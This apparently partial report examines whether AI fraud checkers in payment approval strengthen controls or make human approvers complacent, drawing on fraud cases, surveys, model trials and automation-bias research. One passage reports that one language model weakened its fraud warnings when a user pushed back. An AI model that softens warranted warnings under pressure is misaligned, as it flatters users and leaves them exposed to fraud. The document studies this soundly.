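# Whether AI checks on payment approvals make people better or worse at catching fraud

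## How payments are approved and where an AI checker fits

Payment approval is how an organisation decides whether money may leave its account. One person usually prepares the payment, and one or more approvers must consent before the money is sent. Some organisations now add an AI checker, a model that scores, flags, holds or clears payment requests. The model may catch frauds that the approvers would have missed. It may also make approvers check more or less carefully, which could add to or reduce that benefit.

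A criminal case from November 2026 gives an idea of what approvers face. The Department of Justice press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced federal charges in New York against three men over an alleged $129 million fraud. Prosecutors say the men and their associates used AI, which the prosecutors call "super intelligence", to impersonate company executives. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would receive an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI mimicked the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller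 then referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who eventually gave the wire instructions. The six losses itemised in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Extradition requests for the three men are pending, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

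At least one attempt failed. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that in October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a wire of $2.85 million, which the operations department stopped at the last moment. Prosecutors describe this in half a sentence of the indictment, and *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa) points out that they do not explain why the department stepped in. The reason could have been a second approver, a routine call to the real chief executive, a software alert or luck. A month later, prosecutors say, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme.

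This is a form of business email compromise, fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, or takes over their account, to obtain a payment. It works without AI. In a case that ended in a guilty plea, the Department of Justice described a scheme that used only phone calls and spoofed email accounts to take money from at least 15 US businesses between July 2018 and March 2019. The caller claimed to be a senior executive or board member of the victim's European parent company. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, reports that business email compromise caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Most of that fraud involved wire transfers, according to CyberScoop.

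The Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 465 corporate treasury practitioners. Of their organisations, 76% had faced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025 and 74% had faced business email compromise, while 17% used AI against payment fraud. Financial losses were reported by 48% of organisations with revenue under $1 billion and 66% of those with higher revenue.

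The share of U.S. companies subjected to fraud fell from 80% in 2023 to 79% in 2024 and 76% in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *76% of U.S. Companies Were Subjected to Fraud in 2025* (2026). But more than 400 risk professionals at financial institutions, surveyed in late 2025 for Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), described rising fraud attempts and losses, with more impersonation. Both trends can be true because the treasury survey counts organisations that met fraud at least once, so a company that received one fake invoice counts the same as one that received a hundred. For the same reason, the 76% doesn't measure the share of *payments* that are fraudulent, which is the number that matters most for an AI checker.

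### One payment from invoice to release

Suppose a food manufacturer owes a packaging supplier $48,000. Procedures vary by company, and a small firm may combine several of the jobs involved, but a common sequence is as follows.

The supplier emails an invoice. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles incoming bills, enters the amount, invoice number and due date into the accounting system and compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of the delivery. The system normally takes the supplier's bank account from the supplier record, a file of names, addresses and account details, so the clerk does not type it in.

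That makes the supplier record a good target. A criminal who persuades someone to change one line in it redirects every later payment to that supplier, and each of those payments will match a real invoice for goods that arrived. *AI AND THE FUTURE OF TREASURY*, a marketing page from the bank PNC, cites the same treasury survey. It reports that in 80% of email fraud, criminals posed as third parties to ask for changes to account or payment details, and that 79% of organisations reported fake invoices from impersonated suppliers. The second figure cannot cover all respondents, since only 76% encountered any fraud. It probably covers only those that encountered business email compromise. Even so, fraud through ordinary supplier invoices looks at least as common as fraud through calls from someone posing as the chief executive.

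Next, the manager whose budget pays for the packaging confirms that the company ordered it at that price. The manager knows the purchase well but could not tell a correct account number from a wrong one.

A treasury analyst then gathers the week's approved invoices into a batch and loads it into the bank's online portal, where a colleague opens and approves it. The colleague sees a payee name, an account number, an amount and a date, perhaps on one line among a hundred. The invoice is in another system, and the email that asked for new bank details is in someone else's inbox. Finally, the bank runs its own checks and sends the money. Among fraud victims, only 30% recovered more than three quarters of what they lost and 20% recovered nothing, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026).

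The clerk has the least authority but has seen the most of how the request came in, while the person who releases the money has seen the least. An urgent wire for a secret acquisition is even harder to check because there is no purchase order or delivery to compare it with, and a fraudster can cite confidentiality to excuse the missing paperwork. Brinsa notes that the targets in the alleged $129 million scheme were typically accounting staff with enough authority to approve a large wire, so one successful deception could get the criminals most of the way to a payment.

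### What the two-person rule guards against

The usual safeguard is the two-person rule, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, which requires two different people to consent to a payment before it is sent. U.S. Bank advises its business customers to require dual approval for all payments and to let only people who need to start payments do so. The rule serves three purposes, some better than others.

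The simplest problem is error, such as when somebody adds a zero, pays an invoice twice or picks the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. A second person will notice the mistake if they compare the payment with the invoice. If they only compare it with the list the first person prepared, they will confirm the mistake.

The rule guards against insider theft by preventing one person from moving money alone. The Department of Justice's *Former Financial Director for Multinational Consulting Company Indicted* describes a finance chief accused of stealing more than $8.2 million over a decade and falsifying the accounts to hide it. According to the fuller text of the release on the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the director allegedly started more than 300 fraudulent wires between January 2015 and May 2025, and had access to the company's banking, accounting, bookkeeping and payroll. Prosecutors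 do not say whether anyone else had to approve the wires. If someone did, that person approved more than 300 allegedly fraudulent transfers. Otherwise, requiring a second approver would at least have forced the director to deceive or recruit a colleague for each one.

A fraudster can get past a two-signature rule by recruiting the other signer, and this does happen. In a case against senior staff of a telecommunications company's American subsidiary, the Department of Justice alleges that several people worked together to keep a departed employee on the payroll and had the salary paid into an account of their own from August 2020 to May 2025. When the head office's human resources department asked for an exit interview, the group allegedly found someone to impersonate the employee, and later used AI to put the employee's face on the impostor for a video call.

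Deception from outside is the hardest of the three to stop. A thief inside the company has to worry that the second approver will look closely, so the rule deters some thefts even when that approver is fairly lax. A deceived employee has no such worry, because they believe the payment is genuine and will vouch for it. If the second approver just asks them whether it is all right and accepts the answer, the criminal has fooled both people. The rule helps only if the second approver checks evidence that the criminal did not supply, for instance by calling the chief executive on a number the company already had.

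The alleged fraudsters seem to have understood this. Prosecutors say one of them kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's call. In a passage Brinsa quotes, if the employee asked whether any colleague had signed the nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected the question and that the "answer is not yet". After that, the employee would have felt disobedient for talking to a colleague, even privately.

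### Three places for an AI checker

A model can enter this sequence at three points, and the choice settles who can overrule whom.

The AI checker can act as a gate before people look at a payment. As soon as the clerk enters the $48,000 invoice, the model compares it with the supplier's history. Suspicious requests go to a reviewer, a person who examines payments or alerts that a system has picked out, and the rest go to the approvers. The reviewer can let a flagged request through, and the approvers can refuse a payment that the model passed, but only if it still reaches them. A company may let the model clear small or routine payments outright, in which case no one is left in the sequence to reverse a wrong clearance.

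An AI checker can supply a score and leave the decision to the approvers. The approver opens the payment and sees a number or a coloured warning next to it, perhaps with a reason such as "bank account changed six days ago". The approver can pay despite a high score or refuse despite a low one, so the checker can help or harm only by influencing the approver's judgement.

An AI checker can also hold a payment after the approvers have consented, until a reviewer has examined it, perhaps by phoning the supplier. The hold temporarily overrides the approvers' decision, but the reviewer can release the payment. From the company's side, the bank's own screening works the same way, because the bank can still stop a wire that everyone in the company has approved. The back office in New York served the same purpose as a hold, whatever prompted it to act.

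These arrangements can go wrong in different ways. If the approvers work exactly as they did before the model was added, a hold cannot let through a fraud they would have stopped, because both of them must still approve every payment that leaves. A gate that clears payments by itself can let such a fraud through, and so can a reassuring score on a fraudulent request. A hold can weaken approval only if the approvers change how they work, for example by checking less because the system has usually been right (automation complacency).

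### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Three numbers describe a checker's effect on payments, wherever it sits in the approval process. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent payments it detects. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all payments that are fraudulent. The first two depend on the model and how its owners tune it, while the base rate depends on how often criminals get a request into the queue.

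In an invented example, a company makes 100,000 payments, of which 20 are frauds, so the base rate is 1 in 5,000. Its AI checker has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total | Share that is fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,018 | about 1 in 57 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 98,980 | about 98,982 | about 1 in 49,000 |
| All payments | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

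The checker catches 18 of the 20 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 99,980 legitimate payments, or about 1,000, so a reviewer sees about 55 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one among those flagged. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). This share falls as fraud gets rarer. With 2 frauds in the 100,000 instead of 20, the reviewer would have nearly as many alerts to check, but only about 1 in 560 would be real.

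The unflagged payments change just as much. Before the checker, an approver who handles 200 payments a day receives a fraudulent one about every 25 working days. If flagged payments now go elsewhere, the approver receives one about every 247 working days, or roughly once a year. The remaining frauds are the ones the model could not tell from honest payments. The rates don't limit their size, so a checker that misses 2 frauds in 20 may have missed the two largest.

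There are three views of how an AI checker affects payment approval. The first is that it strengthens approval, because the model finds most of the fraud in a volume of payments that no person could examine closely. The second is that it makes people less vigilant, because those who almost never see a fraud, or who see many false alarms, stop checking carefully. The third is that the effect depends on where the model is used in the process, what it shows to whom, and whether anyone still checks the payment against evidence of their own.

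## The case that an AI checker strengthens payment approval

Many payment professionals expect AI checkers to help. Tom Hunt of the Association for Financial Professionals said, when announcing its treasury survey, that combining AI with "traditional controls will ensure the profession stays ahead of evolving fraud tactics". Swift (2025), a financial messaging cooperative, reported on trials in which 13 institutions on its network tested shared fraud detection. Its head of AI, Rachel Levi, said a joint defence "will always be stronger than one put up by a single institution". In *Statement of Renata Miskell*, Miskell (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the US Treasury that fraud declines when agencies get authoritative data in time and use it before they pay.

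Some of these organisations sell fraud protection. Swift offers smaller banks an AI-enhanced service that flags suspicious payments. Truist, the bank that sponsored the survey, advertises fraud protection at the end of the published summary, though the Association says it alone is responsible for the questions and conclusions. The Treasury does not sell such services, but Miskell was describing its own programme to the legislators who oversee it.

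Supporters of AI checkers argue that human approvers miss a lot of fraud and that a model misses different cases. They add that software doesn't tire or defer to a chief executive, and that if it handles the easy payments, people have more time for the doubtful ones.

### Fraud that gets past approvers

Fraudsters succeed in 20 of every 100 attempts, according to the Association's longer summary of the survey (AFP, 2026). This figure is rough because companies can't report frauds they never discovered, which would make the true share higher, or attempts that a spam filter deleted, which would make it lower. It also covers all of a company's defences together, so it isn't the miss rate of the approvers alone.

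The respondents' stories are more informative. At one company, a criminal took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which staff processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". Meanwhile the criminal asked for a change of bank details, and someone entered it before the treasury team could confirm it. At another, accounts payable phoned to confirm new bank details but called the number in the fraudster's email. The money was saved only by accident, because the system failed to update the details, so the first payment went to the real client, and a later wire bounced because the fraudster's account couldn't receive wires. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026), a payments trade press article, makes the general point that a payment can be properly authorised and still be illegitimate.

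Neither company needed AI to avoid this. The control that respondents rated highest was a phone call to an authorised contact on a number from official records. Of the organisations surveyed, 94% had adopted it, and 63% of those found it very effective. An advocate of AI checkers can accept this and still argue that, because nobody phones about every payment, a model is useful for choosing which payments to check by phone.

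### How a model scores a payment

A model can use far more information than is available to the person who releases the $48,000 payment to the packaging supplier. It can compare the payment with every earlier payment to that supplier and with payments to thousands of others. Its data may show that someone changed the supplier's bank account six days ago, that the new account number is also listed under two other suppliers, or that the change came at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar device. A checker can use only the data its owner connects to it, so one that receives only the payment file has no information about devices.

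The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its chief scientist, Thomas, sorts the traces of organised fraud into scale, connections and outliers in the testimony *Fraud and Improper Payments*. Scale means many actions in a short time, such as thousands of benefit applications at once. Connections are shared details, such as one person's identity data behind many claims. Outliers are claims that make no sense for their place or time. An approver who opens one payment at a time could hardly notice scale or connections.

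Developers usually build a scoring model from past payments that investigators have labelled fraudulent or genuine. An algorithm finds statistical relationships between a payment's details and its label. A simplified calculation for the $48,000 payment, with invented frequencies, starts from the base rate of 1 fraud in 5,000 payments, or odds of 1 to 4,999. For each signal, it multiplies the odds by the signal's frequency among frauds divided by its frequency among genuine payments.

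| Signal | Share of frauds | Share of genuine payments | Factor | Odds of fraud so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account changed in the past month | 60% | 1% | 60 | 1 to 83 |
| No record of earlier payments to the account | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1 to 21 |
| Change came from an unfamiliar device | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1 to 4.2 |
| Amount normal for this supplier | 45% | 90% | 0.5 | 1 to 8.3 |

Odds of 1 to 8.3 are a probability of about 11%, so the checker might show a score of 11 out of 100. That probability is more than 500 times the base rate, even though the score looks low.

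Multiplying the factors assumes that the signals are independent, but they aren't. A supplier's new account usually has no payment record, so the second row partly counts the first again. The normal amount is also only weak evidence that the payment is genuine, because a criminal who redirects a real invoice keeps the real amount. Better methods can learn how signals combine. XGBoost, a common one, builds many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

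The effect of a score depends on the threshold the company sets. This payment scored 11. If the company flags everything above 5, a reviewer looks at the payment and perhaps phones the supplier, but if it flags only scores above 20, the payment goes through. An honest supplier that had switched banks, and whose bookkeeper had a new laptop, would also score 11, so the score is a reason to call, but only the call can show whether the payment is fraudulent.

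The threshold for flagging an account strongly affects how many flags are wrong. In Project Hertha, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, tested models on artificial payment data. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports that when a model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of its flags were wrong. Lowering the threshold enough to find 51% of the criminal accounts made 73% of the flags wrong.

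Labelled cases matter even more. In the same project, models trained on them found 39% of the criminal accounts. Models that looked for anomalies found 6%, and more than nine in ten of their flags were wrong. A company that discovers a handful of frauds a year can't train a good model on its own history, so in practice it depends on a bank or vendor that has cases from many customers.

### Different data, different misses

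Project Hertha also offers the best evidence for the claim that different checkers miss different schemes. Its artificial data covered 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions, with 2,000 money-laundering schemes hidden among them. The researchers trained the same kind of model on the data a bank would have and on the data a payment system operator would have. A bank has detailed information about its own customers, but little about where money goes after it leaves their accounts. The operator has every transaction in its network, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of the parties.

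Each model flagged 1% of accounts. The banks' models found 44% of the criminal accounts, and the operator's model found 39%. Adding the operator's risk score to the banks' models raised their share to 49%. They still flagged 1% of accounts, so they also raised fewer false alarms. For schemes of a kind missing from the training data, the share found rose from 33% to 41%.

So a weaker checker improved a stronger one, because it had different information. But detection got worse when the banks relied on the operator's score instead of their own. Combining the two scores helped less than training the banks' models on past investigations to learn when to follow the operator's score.

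Swift's trial also suggests that AI can help catch fraud. It used federated learning, in which a model trains at each bank in turn so that customer data never leaves the bank. In the trial, which used ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned to use real transactions next.

Both trials compared models with other models, so applying their results to approvers is an extrapolation. Hertha also left out business accounts, and its gain was a modest five percentage points. There is still good reason to expect a person and a model to miss different things, because the manager who ordered the packaging knows things about the purchase that no payment history contains, while the model has the history of the bank account. How much a model adds to two approvers depends on how much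 its misses overlap with theirs and whether the approvers use what they know.

### Holding out against pressure

Models that score only payment data have a real advantage because pressure on employees isn't one of their inputs. The calculation in the table doesn't include a chief executive's impatience, and if someone posing as a lawyer frightens an employee into secrecy, the bank account is still six days old. A language model that reads the emails doesn't have this advantage, since the pressure is part of the text it processes.

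*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested how language models respond when someone wants to hear that a fraud is a good investment. Seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, advised on 12 investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six were offers that no competent adviser could endorse, such as a promise of 40% a year with no volatility. The investor opened with either a neutral question or enthusiasm, then pushed back against warnings in up to two further messages. Twenty runs of each combination produced 3,360 conversations. For comparison, 1,201 US adults recruited online in April 2026 each played the adviser for one of the investments.

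| Endorsed in the first reply | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers | 0% | 13–14% |
| Risky but legitimate investments | 0.5% | 41% |
| Ordinary funds | 44% | 78% |

People had misjudged the offers from the start, and the investor's enthusiasm made no significant difference to how often they endorsed the frauds. After the first round of pushback, 16% to 26% of the people who had given a warning said they no longer did, depending on the scenario, compared with 0% to 8% of the models. This second gap is less certain. Far fewer people seemed to have dropped their warnings when a language model graded what they had actually written, and 29% of participants at this stage wrote nothing usable, which suggests that many weren't trying very hard.

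Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger under pressure, while GPT-4o mini's weakened by 2.3 points on a five-point scale. A company that wants a checker whose warnings won't weaken has to test the model it plans to use.

The models gave almost no warnings about the ordinary funds in the bottom row of the table, but the scoring counted replies such as "consult a professional first" as no endorsement. The distinction matters because an AI checker that rejected more than half of legitimate payments would be useless. Still, an adviser who endorses less of everything can more easily avoid endorsing frauds.

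Approving payments resembles this task in that somebody who wants the money to move is arguing with the person or system that could stop it. In most other respects, approving payments is harder. The text of the fraudulent offers contained evidence of the fraud, whereas a redirected invoice may have nothing wrong with it except the account number. Half of the investments were frauds, compared with perhaps one payment in thousands. The participants were members of the public, and none of them had a boss pressing them by phone. Powdthavee notes that a comparison with licensed advisers has yet to be done. The experiment is decent evidence that several language models don't withdraw a clear fraud warning when a user argues, but it compared models with people and didn't test people who had a model's help.

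### Time for the doubtful cases

Software applies the same calculation to every payment, from the first on Monday to the last on Friday, and advocates expect this to free people's attention. If approvers in the invented company spend one minute on each of 100,000 payments, they use about 1,670 hours a year. The checker flags about 1,018 of those payments. Spending half an hour on each flagged payment, enough to find the original order and phone the supplier, would take about 510 hours.

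The company could therefore check every flagged payment carefully in less than a third of the time it now spends looking quickly at everything. The obvious way to free up that time is to spend less of it on payments the model didn't flag. An advocate considers this a sensible use of people's time, though a critic would say it is where the problem starts.

The US Small Business Administration has already used a model in this way. According to Thomas, the agency and its contractor introduced a machine-learning tool in November 2020 to rate applications for loan forgiveness. Automated screening had flagged batches of loans, and the tool helped clear those that looked low-risk. Thomas also warns that if a model makes too many errors, staff may spend more time finding them than the model saves.

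### What companies that use AI report

In the treasury survey, 17% of organisations used AI against payment fraud, and the share was higher among those with revenue of at least $1 billion. Organisations that did not use it mostly cited cost, immature technology, or reliance on existing controls and on their banks. Some of those relying on their banks may still have AI checking their payments, through the bank's own screening.

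Among the users, 49% reported more efficient fraud reporting, 45% better detection of deepfakes and 43% identification of threats in real time. If all 465 respondents answered the question, there were about 79 users, so each percentage represents fewer than 40 people. About 36 users said that AI had improved their detection of deepfakes, but AFP found that only about 25 organisations, 7% of those that experienced fraud, had faced a deepfake attempt. At least some of the 36 must have based their answer on a demonstration, a test or the vendor's claims.

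Even sincere and well-informed answers couldn't show that AI caused an improvement. Users had no matching group of companies without AI to compare themselves with, and companies that adopted AI may have tightened other controls at the same time. People who chose a product also have a reason to think well of it. Comparing losses wouldn't solve this, because large companies use AI more often than small ones, and large companies that experienced fraud were also more likely to lose money. That doesn't show that AI causes losses, since large companies also attract more attacks. A company could learn more by giving the checker to randomly chosen teams first and counting how many planted test frauds each team stopped.

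### Official figures on fraud stopped

The US Treasury has published the largest sums. Its *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* reports $375 million for fiscal 2023, the department's first year of using AI against cheque fraud. Nextgov/FCW (2024) reported $1 billion for fiscal 2024, and Miskell gave a total of more than $1.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025. If those two figures count the same things, 2025 brought in roughly $900 million, so the rapid growth from 2023 to 2024 didn't continue.

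The Treasury's totals can overstate AI's contribution. CDO Magazine credited AI with the more than $4 billion prevented and recovered in fiscal 2024, but its own list ties only the $1 billion in cheque recoveries to machine learning. The rest came from broader screening, identifying high-risk transactions and changes to the payment schedule, some of which may also have involved models. For fiscal 2025, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *New Do Not Pay Dataset* gives a total of $11.7 billion in potential fraud and improper payments detected, prevented and recovered. That total includes Do Not Pay, a service that compares payees with official databases.

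The newest figures come from the same kind of matching. *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2026 the Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments worth $3.7 trillion. It returned about 13,500 of them, or one in about 81,000, worth $175 million, that would have gone to dead people. The Treasury found these payments using a list of deaths rather than a fraud score. A further check, which tests whether a bank account belongs to the intended payee, became fully operational on September 30, 2026. This check could be more useful than a score against a redirected supplier invoice, because it uses evidence that the criminal didn't supply.

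The Treasury can't calculate a catch rate from these sums without knowing how much fraud it missed. GAO puts improper federal payments in fiscal 2025 at about $186 billion, $24 billion more than the year before, but that estimate includes ordinary error as well as fraud. The cheque figures also include money that the Treasury recovered from banks after issuing the cheques, so they are weak evidence about payment approval, though they are good evidence that models can find fraud worth a great deal of money.

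### What the savings say about the approvers

A critic could fairly object that these savings don't show how a model affects the people approving payments. Neither the Treasury nor the treasury survey measured how much fraud approvers caught before and after a model was introduced.

The advocate's best reply is that a company wants to pay fewer frauds, and it can do so even if its staff become less watchful. Suppose approvers used to catch 50% of frauds, and the company adds a model that holds suspicious payments after approval and catches 60% of frauds on its own. The company would stop more frauds than before even if approvers stopped looking, provided that reviewers don't release the frauds the model holds. If the model caught only 30%, the company could stop fewer frauds than before if approvers became less watchful.

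The guarantee also does not cover the arrangement that Thomas recommends, in which a "human in the loop" receives the model's output as advice and makes the final decision. If that person ignores the warning, the model prevents no losses. Advocates must therefore argue that the model improves the person's judgement, for example because a message such as "bank account changed six days ago" gives the approver a fact they lacked and a reason to pick up the phone. That is plausible, and researchers have tested it in experiments with professional fraud analysts.

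## The case that an AI checker makes approvers less watchful

Critics of AI checkers expect approvers to review payments less carefully when a model has already checked them. The research behind this view comes mostly from aviation, medicine and email experiments, so applying it to payments is an inference. The inference is reasonable because many of the people in those studies also had to watch for something rare and serious while software did part of the work.

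### Errors of omission and commission

Automation complacency differs from automation bias, which means following a system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. A complacent approver trusts the system's track record and never opens the invoice. An approver with automation bias may open it, see that the account number is new and approve the payment anyway because the system gave it a low risk score. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Parasuraman and Manzey explained them together in their 2010 review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

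Researchers call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose a criminal has redirected the payment for the packaging supplier's $48,000 invoice, and the model's score is too low to trigger a flag. Before the company had a model, the colleague who releases payments might have compared the account number with last month's. Now the colleague sees no warning and approves the whole batch without making that comparison.

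An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. If the model flags an honest supplier that has just switched banks, and the approver refuses the payment without phoning anyone, the company pays late and annoys its supplier. A wrong reassurance can cost far more. An approver who sees a green "verified" mark next to a fraudulent request may pay it despite a misspelt address in the email that asked to change the bank details.

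*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes experiments on both errors among professional readers of breast X-rays. In a test of omission, ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI had missed a cancer and marked nothing, the readers' median catch rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

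In the test of commission, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

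Both experiments included far more machine errors than a hospital would normally see, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is unknown. If errors were rarer, there would be fewer harmful cases, but readers would also have less reason to doubt the system.

People defer to other people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. An approver might defer in the same way to a colleague who has already signed.

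Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a study for NASA, helps to separate the effect of the machine from ordinary carelessness. Participants dealt with the same events on the same tasks, some with an automated aid and some without. The comparison showed that having the aid caused the errors of omission, though people who had it did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. An AI checker could likewise help approvers catch the frauds it flags but make them more likely to overlook those it misses.

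### How checking declines

An approver can stop checking without deciding to. In the invented company, an approver who handles 200 payments a day receives about one unflagged fraud a year. At a minute per payment, that is more than 800 hours of checking per unflagged fraud, and even a careful person won't recognise every fraud they see.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A department manager who approves payments while also running a budget and supervising staff is in this position.

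Some of the decline is rational. Suppose phoning a supplier costs $20 of staff time, and the company could not recover the $48,000 if it went to a criminal. A call is worth making if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 2,400 (20/48,000). Without a checker, 1 in 5,000 payments is fraudulent, so any sign that roughly doubles the odds of fraud justifies a call. Among payments the checker hasn't flagged, the rate is only about 1 in 49,000, so a sign has to multiply the odds by about 20, and a slightly odd invoice no longer justifies a call.

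This reasoning holds only while the checker works as well as the approver thinks. If criminals change their methods and the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, fraud among the unflagged payments becomes five times as common, at about 1 in 9,900. The approver should go back to phoning about invoices that are only moderately odd, but has no way of knowing that.

Days without a detected fraud look the same whether the approver is checking carefully or not at all. If frauds arrive at random, an approver who stops looking has about a 60% chance of receiving none in the next six months. Each week without a detected fraud seems to confirm that the AI checker is reliable. When a fraud gets through, the company may learn of it only when the real supplier asks for its money.

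Hospitals have overlooked a failing model in this way. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a model performs across a population. Approvers also see payments one at a time, and they are even less likely to notice a miss, since a sepsis patient gets visibly ill.

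Warning people about complacency has had discouraging results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained participants to recognise automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and two-person crews did no better than individuals. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a hiring study in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs made no difference. An annual training video is therefore probably not enough to solve a company's complacency problem.

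### Rare frauds and the prevalence paradox

Approvers who keep trying may still get worse at catching fraud. Under the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A long enough run of honest payments could therefore make approvers miss more fraud even if they don't trust a machine to catch it.

Rarity could make an approver worse at telling frauds from honest payments, which psychologists call lower sensitivity, or more reluctant to call anything a fraud, which they call a shift in criterion. The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the false alarm rate and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An approver who catches 80% of frauds and wrongly questions 10% of honest payments has a *d′* of about 2.1. If that approver becomes reluctant enough to question only 1%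 of honest payments, the catch rate falls to about 42%, even though *d′* has not changed.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the low-prevalence effect with email. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60) were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

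Sawyer and Hancock called the implication a "prevalence paradox". As automation removes attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss the ones that remain. They also considered whether an attacker could cause this deliberately, hacking the human operator rather than the software.

The paradox concerns the share of attacks that succeed, not the number. A filter that cut 60 attacks to 3 would let at most 3 succeed. People who faced all 60 would have to catch more than 95% of them to let fewer than 3 through. A filter can therefore make each remaining attack more likely to succeed and still leave the company safer.

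The experiment was also small, with 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Kaspersky sells training against phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal information or plant malicious software, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the result, but it advised readers not to accept the conclusion blindly. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the 1% rate rests on 11 people and 33 attacks. A 1% rate is also high for payments, 50 times the invented company's rate of 1 in 5,000, and the logarithmic curve may not continue down to rates that low.

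Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) report three experiments on how people classify emails, one of which suggested that sensitivity falls when phishing is rare. But participants in all three did little better than chance, so their sensitivity had little room to fall.

Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding using real emails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant saw. Wei found no significant difference between the groups in sensitivity, criterion or the share of attacks missed, so the study did not replicate the finding. It is a master's thesis, and Wei notes that it didn't account for how well participants knew English, but it is the closest repeat of the 2018 experiment covered here.

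Sawyer's other studies also support the effect. In simulations of driving, cyberattack and battlefield decisions, Sawyer (2015) found in a dissertation that people were more accurate when targets were more frequent. Sawyer and colleagues, in *Cyber Vigilance*, found the same among people monitoring for cyberattacks, whose performance also worsened when events came faster. These results make the effect more plausible for approvers with long queues, but they don't replace a replication by other researchers.

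Rarity aside, unflagged fraud may be harder to recognise because a checker that removes the crude attempts leaves approvers with the convincing ones. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* reports an experiment in which people were worst at detecting the phishing emails that most resembled legitimate ones.

These convincing frauds may be the expensive ones, in which case a less watchful approver can cost a company a great deal. In an invented example, a company faces 80 crude frauds of $10,000 each and 20 tailored frauds of $1 million each, and its approvers catch half of each kind. The company then adds an AI checker that catches 90% of the crude frauds and 20% of the tailored ones.

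| | Frauds paid | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers alone, catching 50% | 50 | $10.4 million |
| With checker, approvers still catch 50% of the rest | 12 | $8.0 million |
| With checker, approvers catch 10% of the rest | about 22 | $14.5 million |

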